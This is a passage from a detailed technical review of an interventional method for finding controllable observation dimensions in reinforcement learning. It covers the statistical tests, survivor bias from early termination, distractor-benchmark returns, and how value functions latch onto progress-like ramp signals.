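It does this for h = 1, 5 and 10 to catch delayed effects. Readings within a trajectory depend on one another, so treating all 200 as independent would overstate the sample size. With one number per trajectory, the test compares two groups of 80 independent values.

For a noiseless ramp with κ = 0.005, every change is positive, so the changes add up to the total rise, 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632. Dividing by 200 windows gives 0.0032 for h = 1, regardless of the torques. For a joint angle, suppose the baseline torques swing the knee by 0.3 radians to either side every 50 steps. Uniform torques mostly cancel, so suppose they only make the knee jitter, with independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per step.

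| Steps between readings | Ramp, either group | Knee angle, baseline | Knee angle, random torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.025 |

A Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, then compares the group means:

t = (baseline mean − random mean) / √(s₁²/80 + s₂²/80)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across trajectories. If they are 0.004 and 0.002 for the knee at h = 1, the denominator is 0.0005 and t is 32, far larger than chance would produce. A noisy ramp gives a t near zero. Changing a variable's units from metres to kilometres doesn't affect t, though it can affect the variance selector.

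Each dimension now has three p-values, one per horizon. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest by three to allow for the three chances of a false alarm. False alarms also accumulate across dimensions. With 50 distractors and a 5% threshold, two or three would pass by luck.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of distractors among the dimensions kept. It sorts the d p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05k/d, and keeps every dimension up to that position. For example, the Reacher arm has 6 true dimensions and 50 distractors. If the true dimensions all have tiny p-values and the smallest p-value among the distractors is 0.004, that distractor ranks seventh. The limit there is 0.05 × 7/56 = 0.00625, so the procedure keeps it by mistake. If the distractor had ranked first, the limit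 would have been 0.0009 and the procedure would have dropped it.

The procedure produces a mask and, unlike the passive selectors in the comparison, does not require the number of true dimensions as an input.

### Assumptions, and how well they held

Liu and colleagues assume that each dimension is either controllable or entirely exogenous, that the agent can override its actions, that the causal structure stays fixed during the test, and that real influence changes the distribution of the readings. They relax or test several of these assumptions.

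To test the protection against confounding, they added a hidden process that disturbed the probe policy's actions and drove 12 extra distractors. Across three tasks, the mask's F1 score was 0.949 when the hidden process affected both the actions and the distractors, and 0.934 when it affected neither. F1 combines precision, the share of kept dimensions that are controllable, with recall, the share of controllable dimensions that are kept.

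The first version of the paper states that the test statistic does not depend on whether confounders are present. This claim is too strong, because the confounder still influences the actions in the baseline trajectories. This influence can make a real effect easier or harder to detect, but it cannot create a false effect, since the distractor's distribution is the same in both groups.

The baseline does not need a trained policy. On the Cheetah and Reacher tasks, training the probe policy for up to 160,000 steps did not change the mask. On the Walker, F1 fell from 0.94 with the untrained policy to 0.90 after 80,000 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the trained robot visiting a narrower range of states, but the scores are averages over three seeds, so they are weak evidence that training makes the mask worse.

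For partial control, they mixed an action-driven component g with slowly wandering noise z:

x at t+1 = α g + (1 − α) z

The test found all such dimensions on the Cheetah and Walker tasks once α reached about 0.05, and precision never fell below 0.92. Liu and colleagues describe this level as about 5% causal variance, but 5% is the weight on g. If g and z vary equally and independently, g contributes 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.3% of the variance. The test probably detected such a small contribution because it measures change from step to step, and random torques make g change much faster than z. A slow effect mixed with fast noise would be harder to find.

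#### Effects on the level alone

Measuring only step-to-step change can miss an effect on a sensor's average. If random torques moved the average from 0 to 1 but left the step-to-step jitter unchanged, Δ would be the same in both groups. Liu and colleagues built six dimensions of this type into each of three tasks. The published statistic detected 7% of them on the Cheetah, 3% on the Walker and none on the Reacher.

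Testing each trajectory's average reading instead found all the constructed dimensions but missed many ordinary ones. Running both tests, with a joint correction for the extra comparisons, also found all the constructed dimensions and raised overall F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97. On the standard Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, the combined test raised recall from 0.77 to 0.88. On the Cheetah, where the original test already missed nothing, it lowered precision by a few points. Liu and colleagues recommend the combined test when nobody knows how each sensor works, although their main results use the original one.

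#### More false discoveries than promised

Across 60 runs, distractors made up 8.7% of the dimensions kept, above the nominal 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular way, and Liu and colleagues conclude that their p-values are neither.

They do not test that explanation. Many of their distractors imitate the scale and rhythm of real joints, but this doesn't make the noise in one channel depend on the noise in another. The excess could also come from anything that made individual p-values too small, such as trajectories that were not fully independent.

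The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which is valid under any dependence between the tests, brought the rate to 0% and lowered recall only from 0.975 to 0.954. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which is about 4.6 for 56 dimensions. In the Reacher example, the limit for seventh place falls from 0.00625 to 0.0014, so the distractor with a p-value of 0.004 drops out. The stricter limits would help regardless of what caused the excess. Because the correction lowers recall so little, it looks like the better default when letting a distractor through does more damage than missing a joint.

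### When random actions end episodes early

All 160 trajectories in these experiments have the same length because of how the benchmark is designed. *dm_control* states that the suite's tasks have no terminal states, so a Walker that falls over stays in the episode. Many other environments end episodes early. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, a Hopper episode ends by default when the robot's height or angle leaves a healthy range, which usually means it has fallen.

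Suppose that baseline episodes last 200 steps and random torques topple the robot at step 50. Take a ramp with κ = 0.02. Its mean change per step is

(1 − e^(−4)) / 200 = 0.0049 in the baseline group

(1 − e^(−1)) / 50 = 0.0126 in the random group

Actions never affect the ramp's reading, but its average change is 2.6 times as large in the random group because those episodes contain only the steep part of the curve. With little noise, the test would almost certainly keep the ramp.

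The error can still appear when the readings are noisy. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise hides the difference at h = 1. Over ten steps, the ramp moves ten times as far while the noise stays the same size. The group means are about 0.126 and 0.157, more than six standard errors apart with 80 trajectories in each group. Tests at longer horizons therefore also detect this artefact.

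The combined test is more vulnerable. The ramp averages 0.75 over 200 steps and 0.37 over 50. Even a plain step counter, which passes the test on changes because it rises by exactly one per step, averages about 100 in the first group and 25 in the second.

Comparing the groups at matched steps removes this error. At step 30 the ramp has the same height in both groups, so an analyst can compare the readings at that step, or the changes up to it, among episodes that are still running. This is enough for the ramp if its noise is unrelated to falling.

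Comparing surviving episodes at the same step isn't enough if the signal is related to the risk of falling. Suppose the floor is damp in half of the episodes and the robot carries a humidity sensor. Under the probe policy (the baseline), 90% of episodes on a dry floor and 70% on a damp one last to step 50. With random torques, the figures are 60% and 20%. Among the survivors, the floor is damp in 0.7/1.6 = 44% of baseline episodes but only 0.2/0.8 = 25% of random ones. The sensor therefore reads higher on average in the baseline group at step 50, although torques don't affect humidity.

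Medical statisticians know this problem from randomized trials. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that treatment and risk factors become dependent among patients who survive to a given time, even if they were unrelated at the start. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes a treatment that halves the death rate in patients with and without other illnesses. The hazard ratio for the two groups combined still moves away from one half after the second time point, because the mix of survivors changes differently in each arm.

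In simulation, the cleanest fix is to let episodes continue after a fall, which Gymnasium's Hopper allows through a setting. On a real robot, the analyst can limit the comparison to an opening stretch that every episode completes. This avoids selection bias but may miss effects that take longer to build up.

### Signals the agent cannot affect but needs

Even a perfect test of influence would produce some bad masks. It would keep the Walker's distance travelled, which is controllable but useless for choosing actions. It would also drop a traffic light, even though a driver needs to see it, because steering and braking don't change the light.

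Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, work out when an agent can safely ignore something it cannot control. They describe someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant to the reward. A bird that the curtain scares away is controllable but irrelevant. The weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither. An uncontrollable variable y can go if it evolves by itself, does not affect the controllable part x, and only adds its own term to the reward:

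expected return = E[Σ r(x)] + E[Σ r(y)]

The second sum is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes the first sum also maximizes the total.

A traffic light fails this condition. Suppose crossing earns 1 when the light is green and −10 when it is red. No sum of one term for the car and one for the light can reproduce those rewards, and the best action depends on the light. In sailing, wind fails for a different reason, which is that it moves the boat. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the curtain example, the weather changes how much light an open curtain lets in, so its effect isn't additive, but opening the curtain is best in any weather.

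In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues dispute the conclusion they attribute to Wang, Du and colleagues, that a policy needs only variables that are both controllable and relevant to reward. They point out that a driver must respond to the weather and to surrounding cars. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Wang, Du and colleagues also name traffic lights and wind as things an agent must not ignore, and their method discards only what meets the additive condition. Liu, Huang and colleagues call a variable "uncontrollable" if the action has no direct effect on it. This includes the surrounding cars, although they note that other drivers react when our car cuts in. A test of influence with a long enough horizon would therefore keep those cars and drop the weather.

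Some current designs, such as *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world model trained without rewards, choose actions from the controllable part alone. The paper acknowledges that this cannot capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object blocking the view. Jha and colleagues' model, described earlier, instead keeps a group for uncontrollable information that matters to reward.

Another way to widen a mask is to use the causal graph. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) keep every variable that actions affect and every variable that influences one of those. For a robot that opens doors, their method would keep an obstacle that might block a door and drop a clock on the wall. This handles the wind, but it fails if the reward depends on a dropped variable. They give the example of a reward for opening a door when the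 clock shows 1 pm, and assume that such tasks are uncommon.

The agent can randomize its actions and check whether their effect on reward changes with the signal. It can't intervene on the ramp or the traffic light, because it controls neither, and it shouldn't add back every signal that predicts reward, because the ramp does too. Crossing helps when the light is green and hurts when it is red. The effect of a torque may also seem to change with the ramp, because the robot's posture differs early and late in an episode. That difference should disappear among moments with the same posture and velocity, while the traffic light's effect remains.

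### The same timer, with and without a deadline

Whether an agent needs a clock depends on the task definition. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that really end at a deadline from tasks in which the time limit is only a convenience for training. When the deadline is real, the observation should include the remaining time, as in their stay-or-jump task.

Another of their examples is a driver stuck behind a queue of cars. Waiting advances the car one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking advances it with probability 80% but causes a crash, which ends the episode, with probability 10%. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. Suppose that the car is one slot away, and that an overtaking attempt leaves it in place the remaining 10% of the time. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking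 if necessary succeeds with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

Overtaking immediately and trying again if nothing happens gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should now wait. An influence test would drop the timer that distinguishes these cases, because no action affects it.

Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the observations in standard robot tasks, which improved performance on several. The Hopper robot learned a "photo finish", throwing itself forward as time ran out to gain distance. That behavior is a failure if the robot is meant to keep going, so for that case they leave the timer out and have the learning algorithm include the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued. A Hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

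Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* makes the same distinction between an ending that belongs to the task and one that only cuts the recording short. The suite's tasks have no deadline of their own, so Liu and colleagues are right to count their ramps as useless there. In a task with a fixed deadline, a ramp could serve as a timer, because elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies, as Pardo and colleagues note. It would be a poor timer, though, because with κ at 0.005 the ramp is almost flat by step 1000, and slight noise would hide the time when the deadline is close. The designer would do better to supply a proper timer and exempt it from the mask.

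### Cost, safety and what random actions never reach

The 32,000 steps are about a tenth of the 300,000 that Liu and colleagues then use to train each agent. In simulation, the test takes two to three minutes on one processor core, compared with about 27 minutes for a training run. A real robot making 50 decisions a second would need to move for about 11 minutes, plus the time for 160 resets. Half of that movement would use random torques across the full range, which could damage a heavy machine. Liu and colleagues say that physical systems need a safe exploration protocol, but they ran all their experiments in simulation.

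Narrowing the range of the random torques makes the test safer, but it can then find only effects that appear within that range. An engineer could also switch between two safe controllers at random, although this would miss the actions' influence on any variable that both controllers hold at the same value, such as torso height.

The passive alternative, comparing actions and readings at the same step across existing episodes, needs no new movement at all.

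| | Randomized test | Passive comparison at matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| New data | About 32,000 steps | None, if the log has enough episodes |
| Physical risk | Falls and wear from random torques | None beyond the original recording |
| Hidden cause such as daylight | Causes no false alarm if the policies alternate at random | Can cause a false alarm |
| Policy that reads the signal | Causes no false alarm | Can cause a false alarm |
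| Actions identical in every episode | No obstacle | Cannot detect control |
| Situations covered | Those that the probe policy and random torques reach | Those that the behaviour policy reached |

A machine that already has a long log can reasonably start with the passive comparison. It can then take random actions to determine whether they influence the dimensions that remain in doubt, which requires less probing than starting from scratch.

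Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, use a method between the two, comparing recordings from two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Controllable features develop differently in the two sets of recordings, while uncontrollable ones follow the same dynamics. Recordings of two drivers on different roads would not qualify, because the roads would differ as well as the driving. The algorithm does not need a record of the agents' actions. It requires that the agents ignore the uncontrollable features when they act and behave differently enough in every controllable state, and that controllable states change deterministically. They have demonstrated it only on a toy problem.

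The harder problem with random actions is that they reach too few situations. Uniformly random torques will almost never make a Walker walk or bring an arm into contact with a small object, so a test based on them can miss control that exists only in those situations. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) proves that data from a random policy are enough when some causal model fits the environment perfectly. When noise prevents a perfect fit, a random policy may visit the informative situations too rarely.

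In their grid world, an agent collects keys, opens chests and eats food to stay healthy. The key lies near the food, so the agent usually has a key when it eats, and the causal model wrongly learns that holding a key improves health. Noise in the food observations makes the model more likely to rely on the key. To correct the model, the agent must repeatedly use up its key on a chest and then eat without one, which a random policy very rarely does often enough.

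Volodin and colleagues therefore reward the agent for finding its model's errors. One reward is the model's prediction error. Another tests a single suspected link by rewarding the agent for having many keys and low health at the same time, a combination that the link would make unlikely. A third rewards it for setting a chosen variable to a chosen value. Retraining the model on the resulting data recovered the correct causes of health more often than training it on data from random actions. Prediction error worked best on the fixed map, because the other two rewards depend on picking the right link or variable to test, and agents trained with them stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew.

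## What the distractor benchmark measured

To test whether the masks helped agents learn, Liu and colleagues trained agents on the dimensions that each selector kept and compared their returns. Passive selectors did badly in most settings, but the results don't isolate the effect of progress signals, because every set of distractors that contains ramps also contains many other channels.

### The tasks and the distractors

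The benchmark uses six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Observations have 24 true dimensions in Walker, 17 in Cheetah, 15 in Hopper, 9 in Finger, 6 in the Reacher arm task and 5 in Cartpole. In Finger, a jointed finger spins a hinged body, and in Cartpole, a cart swings a pole upright. The benchmark has twelve settings, of which six add 50 distractors to each observation and the rest add 6 or 100.

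| Distractors added | Independent noise and oscillators | Imitations of real sensors | Reward-correlated channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 28 | 6 |
| 100 | 26 | 60 | 14 |

The reward-correlated channels are the ones built on the ramp. Going from 6 to 50 changes both the number and kinds of distractors, so a drop in return between the two settings could come from either change.

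The agents learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its actions fairly random. Each agent trains for 300,000 steps, equivalent to 300 full episodes, and every setting has five runs with different random seeds. The passive selectors receive the true number of dimensions, while Interventional Boundary Discovery, which produces the interventional mask, does not. For comparison, one agent receives the full observation, including distractors, and an oracle agent receives only the true dimensions.

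### Returns

| Task | True dimensions | Distractors | Full observation | Oracle | Interventional mask | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walk) | 24 | 6 | 857 | 785 | 854 | 705 | 884 |
| Walker (walk) | 24 | 50 | 902 | 785 | 792 | 129 | 220 |
| Walker (walk) | 24 | 100 | 414 | 785 | 842 | 87 | 81 |
| Cheetah (run) | 17 | 6 | 508 | 472 | 429 | 161 | 270 |
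| Cheetah (run) | 17 | 50 | 113 | 472 | 479 | 38 | 70 |
| Cheetah (run) | 17 | 100 | 63 | 472 | 436 | 33 | 62 |
| Reacher (hard) | 6 | 6 | 748 | 925 | 939 | 197 | 476 |
| Reacher (hard) | 6 | 50 | 12 | 925 | 929 | 12 | 7 |
| Reacher (hard) | 6 | 100 | 8 | 925 | 907 | 13 | 9 |
| Cartpole (swing-up) | 5 | 50 | 725 | 821 | 834 | 78 | 161 |
| Finger (spin) | 9 | 50 | 365 | 775 | 587 | 1 | 4 |
| Hopper (hop) | 15 | 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

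On the Reacher with 50 distractors, the interventional mask raised the return from 12 to 929. The passive selectors usually did worse than no selection. On the Walker with 50 distractors, for example, selecting by mutual information gave a return of 129, compared with 902 for the full observation. The variance selector, which is not in the table, had returns between 0 and 84 on the six tasks with 50 distractors.

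The 902 is also higher than the oracle's 785. Fifty distractor channels are unlikely to improve walking, and the oracle's returns had a standard deviation of 128 across seeds, so a gap of 100 points on this task may be due to chance. The oracle never sees the distractors, so the same oracle figure appears in all three Walker rows, and an unlucky set of oracle runs would make the mask look better by comparison in every row.

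Liu and colleagues count the mask as matching the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is presumably Finger, where the mask scored 587 and the oracle 775, although both figures have standard deviations of about 180 and the gap is less than two standard errors. One of the 11 matches is Hopper, where even the oracle scored only 6. That match doesn't show that the mask works, because no agent there learned to hop.

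### How returns fall as distractors increase

To see how quickly extra channels hurt an agent that receives everything, the researchers also trained agents with 6, 24, 50, 100 and 150 distractors on the Walker, Cheetah and Reacher, with three seeds each. Where there were at least as many distractors as true dimensions, they fitted the curve

return / oracle return ∝ (distractors / true dimensions)^(−1.71)

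The 95% interval for the exponent's size runs from 1.08 to 2.23. If the size is 1.71, doubling the number of distractors per true dimension cuts the relative return to 31% of what it was. At the ends of the interval, doubling cuts it to 47% and 21%, respectively. With the interventional mask, the fitted exponent is 0.002, so the return hardly depends on the number of distractors.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that the curve holds for every task, and in their main results a higher ratio of distractors to true dimensions did not always mean a lower return. The full-observation agent earned 88% of the oracle's return on Cartpole, which has ten distractors per true dimension and was not used to fit the curve. It earned only 24% on Cheetah with 50 distractors, which has about three per true dimension. How hard the task is to learn in 300 episodes probably matters as much as the ratio.

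The numbers of ramps and other distractors all rise with the total, so the decline cannot show that ramps are especially harmful. Pure noise features, which follow neither the clock nor the robot, can have the same effect. They make up a large share of the inputs in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In one extremely noisy environment, neither SAC nor a second algorithm, TD3, learned a decent policy within a million steps.

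The paper's method starts with 80% of the connections from the inputs missing. During training, it removes connections from the noise features and adds connections to the useful ones. In the same environment, it did about as well as SAC and TD3 do without noise. It also kept its large advantage over them on three walking and running tasks when up to 98% of the inputs were noise. That is 49 noise features for every real one, compared with about 17 in the benchmark's worst case, the Reacher with 100 distractors.

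### A second learning algorithm

TD3 resembles SAC but does not reward the policy for staying random. Liu and colleagues trained TD3 on two tasks with 100 distractors, using the masks they had already computed.

| Task | Algorithm | Full observation | Interventional mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | SAC | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| Walker | TD3 | 142 | 734 | 781 |
| Cheetah | SAC | 63 | 436 | 472 |
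| Cheetah | TD3 | 67 | 356 | 425 |

The mask helps both algorithms, as we would expect if it simply removes useless inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that TD3 is more sensitive to irrelevant inputs because it lacks SAC's bonus for randomness. The Walker results fit that explanation, but on the Cheetah the two algorithms did equally badly with the full observation.

### What a wrong choice costs

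A passive selector keeps a fixed number of dimensions, so it drops a true dimension for every distractor it keeps. If its agent then fails, the cause may be the added distractor or the missing true dimension, and a low return alone is not enough to tell which.

The settings with six distractors separate the two explanations. On the Cheetah, the full-observation agent received all 17 true dimensions and all six distractors and earned a return of 508. The agent that relied on mutual information received 17 of the same 23 dimensions and earned 161. It cannot have had more distractors, so its return was probably lower because it lacked true dimensions. The same reasoning applies to the agents that relied on conditional mutual information (270) and variance (85).

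None of those six distractors was a ramp, so no reward-correlated channel caused the passive selectors' harmful mistakes on the Cheetah.

On some tasks, losing a single measurement can make an agent fail. MotrixLab's *Two-Joint Robotic Arm Control*, the documentation for another implementation of the Reacher, describes an observation of six numbers and a target that moves to a new random position at the start of each episode. If a selector drops the numbers that locate the target, the policy has no information about where to move the arm, even if the selector also removes every distractor.

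The Reacher's returns with six distractors look all-or-nothing. The mutual information method averaged a return of 197 across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 375. One successful run near 950 and four failures near 10 would give almost exactly those figures.

On the Reacher task with 50 distractors, inverse dynamics scored an F1 of 0.67, meaning it kept four of the six true dimensions and two distractors. Liu and colleagues blame the two distractors for the agent's low return, writing that "this small leakage reduces return from 929 to 28". The missing true dimensions are a better explanation, because with 100 distractors on the same task, the interventional mask kept all six true dimensions and about one distractor on average, and its agent achieved a return of 907.

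Inverse dynamics was far more accurate on the Cheetah with 50 distractors. Its F1 of 0.95 corresponds to about one wrong choice among 17, but the return was only 285, compared with 472 for the oracle. On Finger, its F1 was 0.44, and the agent did worse than it did with the full observation.

Losing other true dimensions does little harm. On the Walker with 100 distractors, the interventional mask missed 15% of the true dimensions, or between three and four of the 24, and its agent achieved a return of 842. The Walker's measurements overlap, so the remaining ones probably supplied the missing information. F1 counts every true dimension equally, so it cannot distinguish a harmless omission from one that makes the agent fail.

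The gradient selector's scores contained information about which dimensions were real, but the resulting mask was still useless. With 50 distractors, its F1 was between 0.44 and 0.50 on four tasks, while choosing the same number of dimensions at random would give between 0.09 and 0.23. But its agents returned 56 on Cartpole, 62 on Finger, 5 on the Reacher and 0 on the Hopper, because the mask left out about half of the true dimensions.

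Distractors can also lower an agent's return when it observes every true dimension. On the Reacher, the full-observation agent had all six true dimensions, but its return was only 12 with 50 distractors, compared with 748 with six. A selector allowed to keep a few extra dimensions would therefore risk little of this damage, and it would lose fewer true dimensions. The passive selectors had to select exactly as many dimensions as there were true ones, so each distractor they selected took the place of a true dimension.

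### Switching a hidden cause on and off

The benchmark's most direct test of confounding is the experiment with 12 extra distractors and a hidden process, mentioned earlier as a test of the interventional mask. The hidden process could disturb the actions, drive the 12 distractors, do both or do neither. Liu and colleagues ran each combination on the Walker, Cheetah and Reacher with five seeds.

Mutual information scored an F1 of 0.919 with both links off and 0.403 with both on. Since the selector keeps as many dimensions as there are true ones, F1 equals the share of its choices that are correct, so wrong choices rose from 8% to 60%. The interventional mask's scores hardly differed between the two cases (0.934 and 0.949). Across all four combinations of the links, the mask included an average of 0.23 of the 12 linked distractors per run.

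A common cause explains only part of the selector's decline. The mutual-information selector's score had already fallen to 0.724 when the hidden process disturbed the actions but did not reach the distractors, so the two had no common cause. The disturbance may have made the actions wander slowly and so match other slowly wandering channels by accident, as in Yule's nonsense correlations. It may also have made the actions' real effects harder to detect. When the hidden process also reached the distractors, the score fell further to 0.403, and confounding can explain only this second drop.

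The hidden process is not elapsed time, so even this part of the fall is not evidence about ramps. The average F1 with both links off, 0.919, is more useful for that. If all 50 original distractors were present, six of them were reward-correlated channels. If mutual information had selected all six on every task, at most 18 of the Walker's 24 choices, 11 of the Cheetah's 17 and none of the Reacher's 6 could have been correct, and the average F1 could not have exceeded 0.47. The actual score was much higher, so mutual information must have rejected most of these channels.

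That fits the data the selector probably used, because the sine-wave probe policy's torques share almost no trend with a ramp.

The benchmark may not have included all six reward-correlated channels. Liu and colleagues write that they added the 12 linked distractors to the set of 50, which should give 62 distractors. But they list totals of 74 dimensions for the Walker, 67 for the Cheetah and 56 for the Reacher, each of which leaves room for only 50 distractors. If the linked distractors replaced others, some or all of the reward-correlated channels may have been among those removed.

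### Which policy supplied the data

Mutual information did well in that experiment with the links off but failed in the main comparison with 50 distractors. The two results may differ because the data differed. Liu and colleagues report using 200 trajectories of 200 steps for conditional mutual information and the gradient selector, but they name the policy that produced the data only for inverse dynamics, which used the probe policy. The paper does not state which policy produced the trajectories scored in the main comparison, or whether all the selectors scored the same ones.

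The returns suggest that mutual information was much less accurate in the main comparison than in the hidden-cause experiment, where its accuracy was 92%. On the Cheetah with 50 distractors, the agent using mutual information returned 38, while the agent using inverse dynamics, which made 95% of its choices correctly, returned 285. On the Walker, the mutual information agent returned 129, while the agent using the interventional mask returned 792 even though the mask missed 14% of the true dimensions. An accuracy of 92% could produce such low returns only if the few mistakes fell on the most important dimensions every time. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments used different trajectories or different estimator settings.

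If the main comparison used a partly trained agent, whose torques change as it gains speed, ramps could have contributed to the failure. If it used the probe policy, ramps probably contributed little, and the 28 imitations of real sensors are a more likely cause. Listing the distractors each selector kept, by type, would help settle this without new training.

### An experiment with ramps only

No run in the benchmark contains reward-correlated distractors alone. Testing them properly would require a simpler observation and a behaviour policy whose actions drift. An observation with the Walker's 24 true dimensions plus 14 noisy ramps would be enough, with no oscillations or imitation sensors.

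The log should come from a Walker trained only on the true dimensions, so that the ramps are not inputs to its policy. Two more logs, one with uniformly random torques and one from the probe policy, would show whether the scores depend on drift in the actions. All episodes should run for the full 1000 steps, because 200-step trajectories would miss much of the ramp's rise.

An analyst would then compute the mutual information between the torques and each of the 38 channels twice, first with all steps pooled and then within blocks of 100 steps. If elapsed time misleads the selector, the ramps should score well above zero only in the pooled data from the trained Walker. Some true dimensions would also score lower within blocks, so the analyst should check whether the ranking improves, not only whether the ramps' scores fall.

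A second set of ramps would serve as a control. Each would follow the same curve as the original, but start at a random point in every episode and wrap round to the beginning after reaching the end. They would take the same values as the originals but would not indicate the step number. If they scored as high as the originals over many episodes, something other than elapsed time would be responsible for their scores.

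Whether the ramps then harm learning is a separate question, and answering it requires agents with four different inputs:

| Input | True dimensions | Ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | All 24 | None |
| Ramps added | All 24 | Those that the selector kept |
| True dimensions removed | Only those that the selector kept | None |
| The selector's own mask | Only those that the selector kept | Those that the selector kept |

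The difference between the first two returns would measure how much the ramps reduce performance when no dimensions are lost. The difference between the first and third would measure the harm from losing dimensions. With five seeds each, the comparison needs 20 training runs, or about nine hours of computing. Five seeds may be too few to detect a small effect of the ramps on the Walker, where the oracle's returns vary by more than 100 points.

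## How value functions and policies come to rely on progress signals

An agent that learns from its own actions can estimate their effects correctly and still base its choices on the wrong inputs. The estimates are sound because, as Schulte and Poupart point out, the agent observes everything its policy used. Write Q(x,a) for the expected discounted reward when the agent observes x, takes action a and then keeps to its policy. Their result can then be written as

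Q(x, a) = Q(x, do(a)).

The average return after an action the agent happened to choose therefore equals the average return if someone had forced that action.

The equation describes the effect of forcing an action. Whether the agent should use the ramp depends on a different intervention, changing the ramp's reading while the robot stays as it is. Ordinary episodes almost never contain that case, such as a high ramp reading with a stationary robot, because speed and the ramp rise together. A network can therefore fit the rewards equally well using speed or the ramp.

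### How a value function picks up the ramp

Suppose a Walker's reward per step follows the same curve as the ramp and levels off at 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value at step t is

V = Σ 0.99^i × 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.005(t+i))) = 29.75 + 60.25 D,

where D is the ramp's reading at step t. One weight on the ramp and a constant predict the value exactly, with no information about the robot.

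Now someone pushes the robot over at step 800, and it takes as long to regain its speed as it took to reach that speed at the start. Its true value drops to 29.75, but the estimate stays at 88.9 because the ramp is at 0.98. More training would correct the error if falls at step 800 were common, but a trained Walker rarely falls.

Rewards that arrive only at the end have a similar effect. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark, where a program generates the levels. The player earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Their agent needs 24 steps for one level and 50 for another, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening screens are worth 7.9 and 6.1. The player should move right in both. The screens differ only in scenery, so an accurate value estimate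 has to use the scenery.

The agent in this example learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which updates a policy using only data the current policy has just collected. After the agent had trained on 200 levels, its value estimate in one Ninja level rose almost linearly with the step number, as the true value does. A single screen doesn't show how many steps remain, so Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the network had memorised features of the level. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't rise linearly. That agent's value estimates were less accurate, but it did better on new levels.

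The same pattern held across agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, where those with larger value errors tended to score higher on new levels. This doesn't prove that accurate values lower those scores, because the number of training levels affects both the errors and the scores.

### Two identical inputs share the weight

Let x₁ be the Walker's speed, scaled so that its steady speed is 1, and let x₂ be the ramp. On the usual trajectories the two are equal. A linear value estimate has a constant and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

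average of (true value − estimate) × input.

The inputs are equal, so both weights receive the same change at every update. If they start at zero, they stay equal. Training stops when they add up to 60.25, so each weight ends at 30.125.

The estimate is perfect as long as the two inputs agree. If the ramp freezes at a reading c, the error is

½ × 60.25 × (c − x₁).

| Robot's speed | True value | Estimate with the ramp frozen at 0 | Estimate with the ramp frozen at 0.80 |
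|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 68.9 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 59.9 | 84.0 |

Freezing the ramp at 0.80, its average over an episode, exposes the problem when the robot stands still but not when it moves at full speed. A test for reliance should therefore include unusual robot states.

The even split depends on the units. If the ramp's numbers are s times as large as the speed's, its weight receives s times the change, and that weight multiplies a number s times as large. The ramp's share of the estimate is therefore s²/(1 + s²), or 80% when s is 2. Extra copies of the ramp also reduce the speed's share. With 14 identical ramps in the same units, it would be one fifteenth. This is one way that added distractors could lower an agent's return, though the benchmark in the previous section did not test it.

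Noise can shift even more weight to the ramp. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the speed sensor and 0.1 in the ramp. Least squares weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance, so the ramp gets nine times the weight of the speed. More data from the same trajectories would not change this, because on those trajectories the ramp is the better measurement of speed.

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a freezing test on a small task with two state variables, one of which, Z, does not affect the reward. SAC reached high rewards in training but did worse when the researchers held Z at zero, and worse still under a larger change. A version of SAC that also learned a reward model failed badly under the larger change because both its policy and its reward model relied on Z.

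### From a timer to a script of actions

A policy can acquire a weight on the ramp without any help from the value function. Suppose the mean torque is a constant plus w times the ramp, and the agent adds random noise to explore. Noise that moves the torque towards its best value raises the return, so the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises expected return fastest, makes that torque more likely. To a first approximation, w changes in proportion to

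average of (best torque − current mean torque) × ramp reading,

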